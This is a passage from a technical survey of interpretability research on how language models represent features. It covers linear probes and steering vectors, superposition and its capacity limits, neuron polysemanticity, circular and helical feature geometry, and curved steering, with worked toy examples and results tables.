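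In simulations with three to seven concepts, vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, whether they came from the activations, the unembedding or one of each. In LLaMA-2 7B, the difference between the representations of French and Spanish sentences matched the French-to-Spanish token direction better than it matched the directions for unrelated concepts, but the similarity was lower than in the simulations. The proof covers only a simplified part of training, so it shows a tendency towards linear representations but doesn't guarantee them.

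Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, dropped the assumption that every concept can be read from the next token, and allowed concepts with more than two values. They proved that, under certain conditions, the final activation is approximately:

λ(x) ≈ A[log P(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability, given the text, of each combination c of concept values. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The approximation improves as the text and next token together come closer to determining the concepts. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the formula implies that their activations differ along a fixed direction. Adding that direction to an activation changes the concept's log-probability, and a linear classifier can read the concept from the activation. A single matrix therefore accounts for all three forms of the hypothesis.

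Liu and colleagues tested this on Park and colleagues' 27 concepts in several model families. They took the dot product of every concept's difference vector with every concept's classifier weights. As predicted, the values were high when the vector and classifier were for the same concept and low otherwise. This is weak support, because the classifiers and difference vectors came from the same word pairs, and unrelated vectors would have low dot products anyway.

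These theories don't explain why some facts have a linear representation and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, and approximated the model's computation with a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b

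Here s is the activation of the subject, such as "France", in a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "Paris". Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used the resulting map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model switched to the intended answer. They call this rate the causality score.

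They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the roughly two trillion training tokens of the OLMo models. The correlation between this count and the causality score was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. The average score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether the pairs reached this count early or late in training.

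Some relations below these thresholds also had good linear maps, so frequency isn't the whole explanation. The study is correlational, so an experiment that changed how often particular facts appear in the training data would be a stronger test.

### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

Park, Jiang, Liu and their colleagues all start from the formula that turns the final activation into token probabilities. Their proofs therefore apply only to the last layer, but most probing and steering takes place in earlier layers.

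Lee and colleagues' survey finds the strongest evidence for linearity in the middle layers. Steering for sentiment and probes for political perspective both work best there. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for six properties, including refusal and sycophancy, worked best at layer 15. Clearly nonlinear representations appeared most often in the last layer.

Researchers don't yet know why middle layers represent features linearly. One suggestion from 2023 is that networks learn representations from which later layers can retrieve information with little computation. This would fit the middle layers, since the layers after them read the residual stream with dot products, but Lee and colleagues consider the suggestion largely speculative. Until there is a better explanation, the proofs for the last layer can't justify using a linear probe at a middle layer such as layer 15.

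### Stating a version that can fail

Two critiques from September 2026 argue that "the linear representation hypothesis" is too vague to be true or false as it stands. Lee and colleagues propose replacing it with separate claims, each about one model M, one place l in the model, one feature f and one collection of texts D. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b satisfy:

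average over D of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

In this formula, h(x) is the activation at l for text x, f(x) is the feature's true value, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ε = 0.05 requires a probe with at least 95% accuracy.

This is a claim about formation. A claim about use also requires a specified intervention on the activation and a prediction of how the output will change. The claim fails if the output doesn't change as predicted, even if the probe is perfect.

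Under this definition, the Othello-GPT results for colour and for ownership don't conflict, because they concern different features. Whether a model counts as representing a feature also depends heavily on the texts. With ε = 0.1, the model that encoded only "happy" would count as representing "cat" on the 100 texts where the two usually went together, but not on texts where they are unrelated.

This limits the claim's generality, since confirming it for one feature in one model provides no evidence about other features or models. Lee and colleagues accept this limit and argue that many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods in settings where nobody has tested it.

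### Steering vectors and probes under a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about a representation must also specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. Suppose an engineer rewrites a model so that every activation h becomes Ah, for an invertible matrix A, and adjusts the later layers so that the output stays the same. A steering vector v and a probe vector w have the same number of entries, but v must become Av to have the same effect, while w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same reading.

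The toy model shows the difference when A doubles the first number of each activation and leaves the second unchanged. The table uses the text about a moderately happy cat.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.3, 0.4) | (2.6, 0.4) |
| Representation vector of "cat" | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probe vector of "cat" | (1, −0.75) | (0.5, −0.75) |
| Probe's reading of "cat" | 1 | 1 |
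| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Effect of adding the representation vector | cat +1, happy 0 | cat +1, happy 0 |
| Effect of adding the probe vector | cat +1.56, happy −0.94 | cat +0.81, happy −0.94 |

The first entry of the representation vector doubles, while the first entry of the probe vector halves. Steering with the representation vector has the same effect in both versions of the model, but steering with the probe vector does not. The cosine similarity between the two vectors also depends on the choice of coordinates.

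Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule can turn probe vectors into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion requires an extra assumption, an inner product that defines lengths and angles. If only rotations are allowed, the ordinary dot product is enough. If uniform scaling is also allowed, cosine similarity still works for comparing directions, but a probe's raw weights no longer determine a definite steering strength. The causal inner product is another choice, and it converts probe vectors consistently because its covariance matrix changes along with the coordinates.

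Many studies make this assumption without stating it when they steer with probe weights or compare them with steering vectors. Lee and colleagues also make it when they extend Park and colleagues' three forms beyond the last layer. They read and steer with the same vector v, so adding αv raises the reading by α‖v‖². The algebra is correct, but in the toy model, reading the text with the vector that adds "cat" gives 1.3 instead of 1.

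One objection is that a trained model has particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that researchers must check that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions.

How freely coordinates can be changed also depends on where in the model they are. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. In the basic version of attention, a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries, so the cosine similarity between two keys is weak evidence of what the model computes. In the residual stream, the rescaling step before each layer generally rules out uneven stretches like the one in the table, so cosine similarities are easier to defend there.

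## How many features fit in one layer

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no choice of probe vectors can remove all the interference between features. How many features a layer can hold depends on how many appear in a text at once and how much error is acceptable when reading them out.

### Dropping features or overlapping them

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. The list x has n numbers. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a vector h with fewer than n numbers, then expands it again:

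h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the representation vector of feature i, and the network reads the feature with the same vector. The constants in b shift each reading up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity.

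| Sparsity | Features stored | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| None | The two most important | At right angles |
| 80% | The four most important | Two pairs, with opposite directions in each pair |
| 90% | All five | A pentagon |

A network without the ReLU step stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

The opposite pairs show why sparsity matters. Suppose two features share one dimension, with the vectors 1 and −1. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. If the second feature is also present, with a value of 0.6, then h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, both wrong. At 90% sparsity, both features are present in only 1% of inputs, so sharing the dimension causes fewer errors than dropping the second feature, which would cause an error in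 the 10% of inputs that contain it.

When five features are represented by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. ReLU removes the negative errors. A negative bias b can remove the positive ones, but it also lowers the readings of features that are present.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20. As sparsity increased, the less important features overlapped first. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used toy models with 1,000 features and found that varying weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights, reliably changed how much superposition the models learned. Most representation vectors had a length close to 0 or 1, so the networks tended to store a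 feature fully or not at all.

These experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but they use synthetic data with known features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

### Interference in 4,096 dimensions

An activation space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than the two-dimensional plane of the pentagon. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. The number of directions that can all be perpendicular to each other within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with d.

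Suppose every feature in a text has the value 1 and a researcher reads one feature with its own representation vector. Each other feature in the text adds a positive or negative error of about 1/64. With 20 other features, most of these errors cancel out, and the typical total is √20/64, or about 0.07. If all 20 errors had the same sign, the total would be 20/64, or about 0.31. In either case, a cut-off of 0.5 would separate a feature that is present from one that is absent.

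With 100 other features present, the typical error is 0.16, or 1.56 if their errors all add up. If the model has a million features and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 700 absent features will read above 0.5, alongside the 100 that are present. With 20 features present, the expected number of such false readings is practically zero. The number of features present at once therefore limits a layer much more than the total number of features it can represent.

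### Linear and nonlinear reading

Garg and colleagues distinguished linear representation, where features enter the activation as fixed vectors, from linear accessibility, where dot products can recover the features' values. They asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m features if at most k are present in any text. Each dot product must recover its feature's value to within a fixed error ε, whichever features are present.

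- If the reader can use any nonlinear method, a number of dimensions on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. This is a 2006 result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
- If the reader must use dot products, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough.
- With dot products, a layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

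The total number of features m appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions, even with linear reading. But doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear reading and roughly quadruples them for linear reading.

To prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues choose random directions and use each one both to represent a feature and to read it. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε/k shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, so with enough dimensions, every pair overlaps by less than ε/k. At most k other features can disturb a reading, so the total error stays below ε.

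The proof of the lower limit uses a table of dot products between every probe vector and every representation vector. The diagonal entries, which pair each probe with its own feature, must be close to 1. Each vector has only d numbers, so the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are so many such pairs that at least 2k features must interfere with the same probe. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so a text containing those k features produces an error above ε.

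In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the formulas to calculate that a million features (m) with 100 present at once (k) would take about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading. A typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures are illustrative, since the formulas leave out unknown constants. Garg and colleagues' lower limit also requires m to be greater than 5k³/ε², which for k = 100 and ε = 0.5 is 20 million features, more than the million in this example. With 20 features present, the same formulas give about 220 and 1,400 dimensions, both well below 4,096.

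The lower limit is also for the worst combination of features. For random directions, the typical error grows only with the square root of k, so the number of dimensions needed to keep it constant is proportional to k, not k². A linear probe may therefore work well on most texts but fail on particular combinations of features.

Garg and colleagues show that the lower limit still holds if the reader adds a constant to the dot product and applies a function such as ReLU. The usual encoder of a sparse autoencoder works this way, and so does a unit in the model's next layer. A feature that only a more complex method can recover is therefore also hard for the model to use in one step.

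These results also help explain why a latent in a sparse autoencoder can have different encoder and decoder directions, which has caused confusion about which is the feature's "true" direction. Suppose we add one long vector to all the representation vectors and another to all the probe vectors, with the two added vectors nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original vectors. The representation vectors now point in almost the same direction as one another, and each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to its representation vector. The readings hardly change, because the added vectors barely affect the dot products. This can't happen if all vectors must have a length close to 1, in which case accurate reading requires each feature's two vectors to nearly coincide.

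### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied what happens when a method for reading features from a model is given familiar features in a combination missing from its training data. For example, the model might represent "dog" as (1, 0), "rain" as (0, 1) and "night" as (−1, −1), with no training text containing all three.

| Text | Activation | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
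| Dog, rain | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Rain, night | (−1, 0) | Yes |
| Dog, night | (0, −1) | No |

A "dog" probe trained on the first two texts has the direction (2, 1) and a cut-off of 0.5. It scores them 3 and −2, so it classifies both correctly. But it scores the text about the dog at night −1 and wrongly classifies it as "no dog".

More varied training data would help, since the direction (2, −1) with a cut-off of 0 classifies all three texts correctly. But no single dot product can read exactly how strongly "dog" is present, because its value is the activation's first coordinate when it appears with "rain" and the first coordinate minus the second when it appears with "night". A boundary such as "dog = 0.5", which is a straight line when plotted against the features, therefore bends when plotted against the activations.

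A nonlinear method can still find the answer by searching for a few features that add up to the activation. If values can't be negative, the only way to make (0, −1) from at most two of these features is one "dog" plus one "night". Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which performs a similar search separately for each activation y. It adjusts the feature values h to minimise:

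½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The columns of W are the representation vectors, which together form the dictionary. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second favours explanations with few features. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for feature values with an encoder that estimates them all in one pass. Because the encoder learns from a fixed set of texts, its estimates can come to depend on which features usually occur together in those texts.

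On artificial data, FISTA with the true dictionary recovered new combinations almost perfectly at every size tested. Sparse autoencoders did much worse, and replacing their one-pass encoder with FISTA while keeping their learned dictionary did not close the gap. Many of the directions in that dictionary were wrong. An older dictionary-learning method found better directions in small problems but also failed when the number of features was large.

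Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested per-activation search with a learned dictionary on real language models. On Pythia-70M, it was the only method trained without labels that beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat a common type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real model, so these tests can't show how much of the remaining error comes from wrong directions.

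### Neurons and the evidence for superposition

Superposition also became a popular explanation for the behaviour of neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Rotating the residual stream leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, but rotating the neurons does not, because the MLP applies its activation function to each one separately. A neuron could therefore have a meaning of its own, yet many seem to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition account, neurons are polysemantic because the network has more features than neurons.

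In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap questioned how common such mixtures are by looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. As they explain in *Part 2*, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

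Work from the company Goodfire supports this. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He argues that neurons often start with one meaning and acquire related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model had one dominant role, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

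This weakens the case for superposition based on neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. That case was already incomplete because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity doesn't require superposition. If two neurons encode two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

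The 1% figure counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron could contribute one concept when it adds its vector in some texts and another when it subtracts it in others, and the figure would not include this because the two never occur together.

More importantly, the result doesn't test whether the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, because all the neurons would write to the same residual stream even if each had a single meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

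The number of active neurons gives a rough idea of how many features a model needs to represent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The residual stream is only a few thousand numbers wide, so the vectors of 286,000 neurons can't all be at right angles to each other. But these neurons may represent fewer than 286,000 features, because several neurons can contribute to the same one.

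Overlap in the residual stream can also mislead researchers who trace connections between features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features that never occur together can still appear strongly connected in a model's weights because the vector that writes one overlaps with the vector that reads the other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

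## Circles, curves and other features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one direction. If a model placed the days of the week in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This contradicts the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a single direction.

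### Days of the week on a circle

In an idealised version, the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1.

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Adding three days to any day means rotating its position by 154°, which moves (x, y) to (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y). Saturday, for example, moves to about (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday's position.

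If the days lie on a line at positions 0 to 6, adding 3 takes Monday to Thursday but takes Saturday to 8, where there is no day. Changing the spacing doesn't help. A linear step along a line multiplies the position by some number a and adds some number b. Seven steps of one day must bring every day back to its starting point, so a⁷ = 1. Then a = 1 and b = 0, so the step doesn't move anything. A model could still use a line, but it would need a nonlinear operation to wrap the large values round.

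Steering with a fixed vector also fails on the circle, because the change needed to move three days forward depends on the starting day. Going from Monday to Thursday takes a change of about (−1.9, 0.4), while going from Saturday to Tuesday takes about (0.8, 1.8).

Any two unrelated features also take up two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of a feature that is two-dimensional in its own right. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

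- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The parts are never active together. An example is "breed of dog" with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. On the circle, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the coordinates aren't independent. Both are also active for almost every day.

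Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close they come. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by how irreducible they looked. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century, all circular, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. It is unclear why the search didn't find more interpretable features.

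To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, which are a form suited to this arithmetic, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map activations to the circle. They then edited the activation at the starting day, moving its circular part to the position of a different day and setting everything else to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries nearly all the information about the day that these models need for the task.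 Because the edit also removed everything else specific to the prompt, the result doesn't rule out a second copy of the day elsewhere in the activation.

Positions between the days also make sense. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday" does.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties, such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 with one straight direction and several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix:

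h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), ..., cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

C is a fitted matrix, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 37 and 47 share a last digit, so they are at the same point on the circle with period 10, but they are at different points along the straight direction and on the circle with period 100.

Adding two numbers then means adding angles. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives one coordinate of the sum, and a similar identity gives the other. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14–18 then build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

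To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score at the best layer. For comparison, they inserted the original activation, its nine main directions of variation, and a fitted polynomial.

| Task | Original activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
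|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did well on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers. Deleting the helix from the activation also hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. On the other three tasks, the nine main directions did better than the helix, so the models probably encode something about numbers that the formula misses.

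### Why the curves bend

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general account of such shapes. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999 or the colours around a colour wheel. If each value has its own direction in the activation space, and nearby values have nearby directions, then the directions form a shape with the same connections as the feature, so the years form a curve and the colours form a loop. A smooth shape of this kind, in any number of dimensions, is called a manifold.

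In GPT-2, the years lie along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but the curve extends through more dimensions than a timeline requires. In Mistral, the circles of days and months also bend into a third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show.

Modell and colleagues suggest that bending a line of values into a curve lets later layers compute more with a dot product. Suppose a model represents the start, middle and end of a century as 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. A dot product can only rise or fall along the line, so no cut-off selects only the middle. If the model adds the square of each value as a second coordinate, the points become (0, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1). Their dot products with (1, −1) are 0, 0.25 and 0, so a cut-off of 0.2 selects only the middle.

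On a curved shape, the straight-line distance between two activations can be misleading. Modell and colleagues prove that if the cosine similarity between activations falls in a regular way as nearby feature values get further apart, the length of a path along the shape is proportional to the length of the corresponding path between feature values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* provides some evidence for this from model outputs. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were ages, then compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. The correlation was above 0.99 when they measured both along fitted curves, but 0.36 when they measured distances between activations in a straight line.

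Gurnee and colleagues reported another curve in 2025, in a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line of text.

### The geometry of beliefs

When a model is uncertain about a value, its activation may encode a probability distribution. Shai and colleagues studied this in 2024 with a transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every possible belief about three states is a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the belief to another point, and for some processes the points form a fractal. Engels and colleagues report that Shai and colleagues predicted a fractal in the transformer's activations and then found it. Engels and colleagues consider it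 a clear case of a feature that needs several dimensions, although only in a toy setting.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution.

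The activations for different means lay on one curve, and those for different standard deviations lay on another. A set of linear probes, one for each of nine means from 300 to 700, identified the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a single probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on means further from those values. A set of linear probes can therefore read the mean easily, but no single direction works over the whole range.

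### Steering along a curve

If a feature lies on a curve, steering in a straight line can produce activations that the model never produces on its own. On the circle of days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Sarfati and colleagues found a similar problem with their random numbers. They took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference-in-means vector between 300 and 700, which should give a mean of 500. By the time the model's predictions reached that mean, their spread had grown well beyond the intended standard deviation of 100. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A second method, which follows how the probe directions change with the mean, also kept the spread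 steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the difference on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, and then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along this curve or in a straight line. At each step, they compared the output probabilities p with the closest probabilities q on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs:

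distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero if the two distributions are the same. The table gives the total along the path, where lower is better.

| Questions about | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve was on average 2.8 times better than steering along a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, which suggests that the curve matters for what the later layers compute.

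However, both methods start and end at the same activations, so the advantage applies only to the points in between. It matters more for making a moderate change than for simply turning Monday into Thursday. Following the curve also requires knowing the order of the values in advance, and nobody knows whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable curve.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests curved steering on broader behaviours. The method maps each activation into a space that includes products of its coordinates, where a curved pattern can become straight. It adds a steering vector there, maps the result back, and restores any part of the activation that the mapping failed to capture. The paper compares this method with ordinary difference-in-means steering in two small models. The first four rows of the table give the increase in the probability of choosing the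 matching answer, in percentage points. The other rows give the increase in a trait score out of 100, assigned by another language model.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
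| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Raval and colleagues' results for curved steering are mixed, although they describe it as consistently better. It beat straight steering in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but in only three of eight on free-form answers, with one tie. Straight steering had almost no effect on Phi's multiple-choice answers, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain part of the gap there. These scores also measure how strongly steering changed the intended behaviour, not its side effects. The evidence that curved steering has fewer side effects therefore comes mainly from ordered values such as days and numbers.

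### What survives of linearity

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle still lies in a linear subspace, in this case a plane. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say that their features are nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Modell and colleagues state the revised hypothesis as:

activation = Σ ρ(f) v(f), with each v(f) in its own subspace V(f)

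The sum runs over the features in the text. The number ρ(f) is how strongly feature f is present, and the unit vector v(f) gives its value, such as which day it is. In the original hypothesis, v(f) is the same for every text.

Under the revision, an activation is still a sum of separate features. Linear probes can still read the two coordinates of a circle, and researchers can still erase or swap the whole plane. Superposition still applies, with nearly perpendicular subspaces in place of nearly perpendicular directions. However, researchers can no longer assume that one vector is enough to read or steer a feature, or that one latent of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to one feature.

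The reply also needs a limit on the size of the subspace. Any seven points fit in a subspace of at most seven dimensions, so the claim is informative only if the subspace has fewer than seven.

A code based on magnitude is harder to reconcile with linearity. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and must keep the whole sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks stored each position at a different scale, much as the number 2.17 stores the digits 2, 1 and 7. All three digits share one line, so the second digit has no direction of its own. A dot product can't read the second digit, because that requires removing the first and ignoring the third.

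Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts by using each one to change symbols in the stored vector. The table shows how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly, for vectors of different widths.

| Account | Width 48 (%) | Width 128 (%) | Width 256 (%) | Width 1,024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 1 | 18 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 |
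| A scale for each position | 83 | 89 | 91 | 94 |

Networks with enough room used separate subspaces, which suggests that networks use the magnitude code to cope with too little space. The strong hypothesis is false for the small networks, but this isn't evidence that large transformers use such codes. Even with the magnitude code, the successful edit adds a vector. Changing 2.17 to 2.57 means adding 4 × 0.1. The result therefore contradicts linear accessibility, which is Garg and colleagues' term for being able to read features with a dot product, but not the idea that features add up.

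### Fillers and roles

Sequences also raise the question of how a model encodes which item is where. If the activation for "the dog will see the cat" were just the sum of a vector for each word, it would be the same as for "the cat will see the dog". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind each item, or filler, to a role such as "subject". The activation then encodes a sum of products:

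Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the filler's vector, rᵢ is the role's vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second and puts the products in a table. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "cat" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). The table for "the dog sees the cat" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the columns swap for "the cat sees the dog". Multiplying the table by (1, 0) gives the subject's vector. A linear map turns the table into an activation.

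Reading a role this way works only if the role vectors are linearly independent. The magnitude code can be written in the same form, but its roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which aren't independent, so the method fails.

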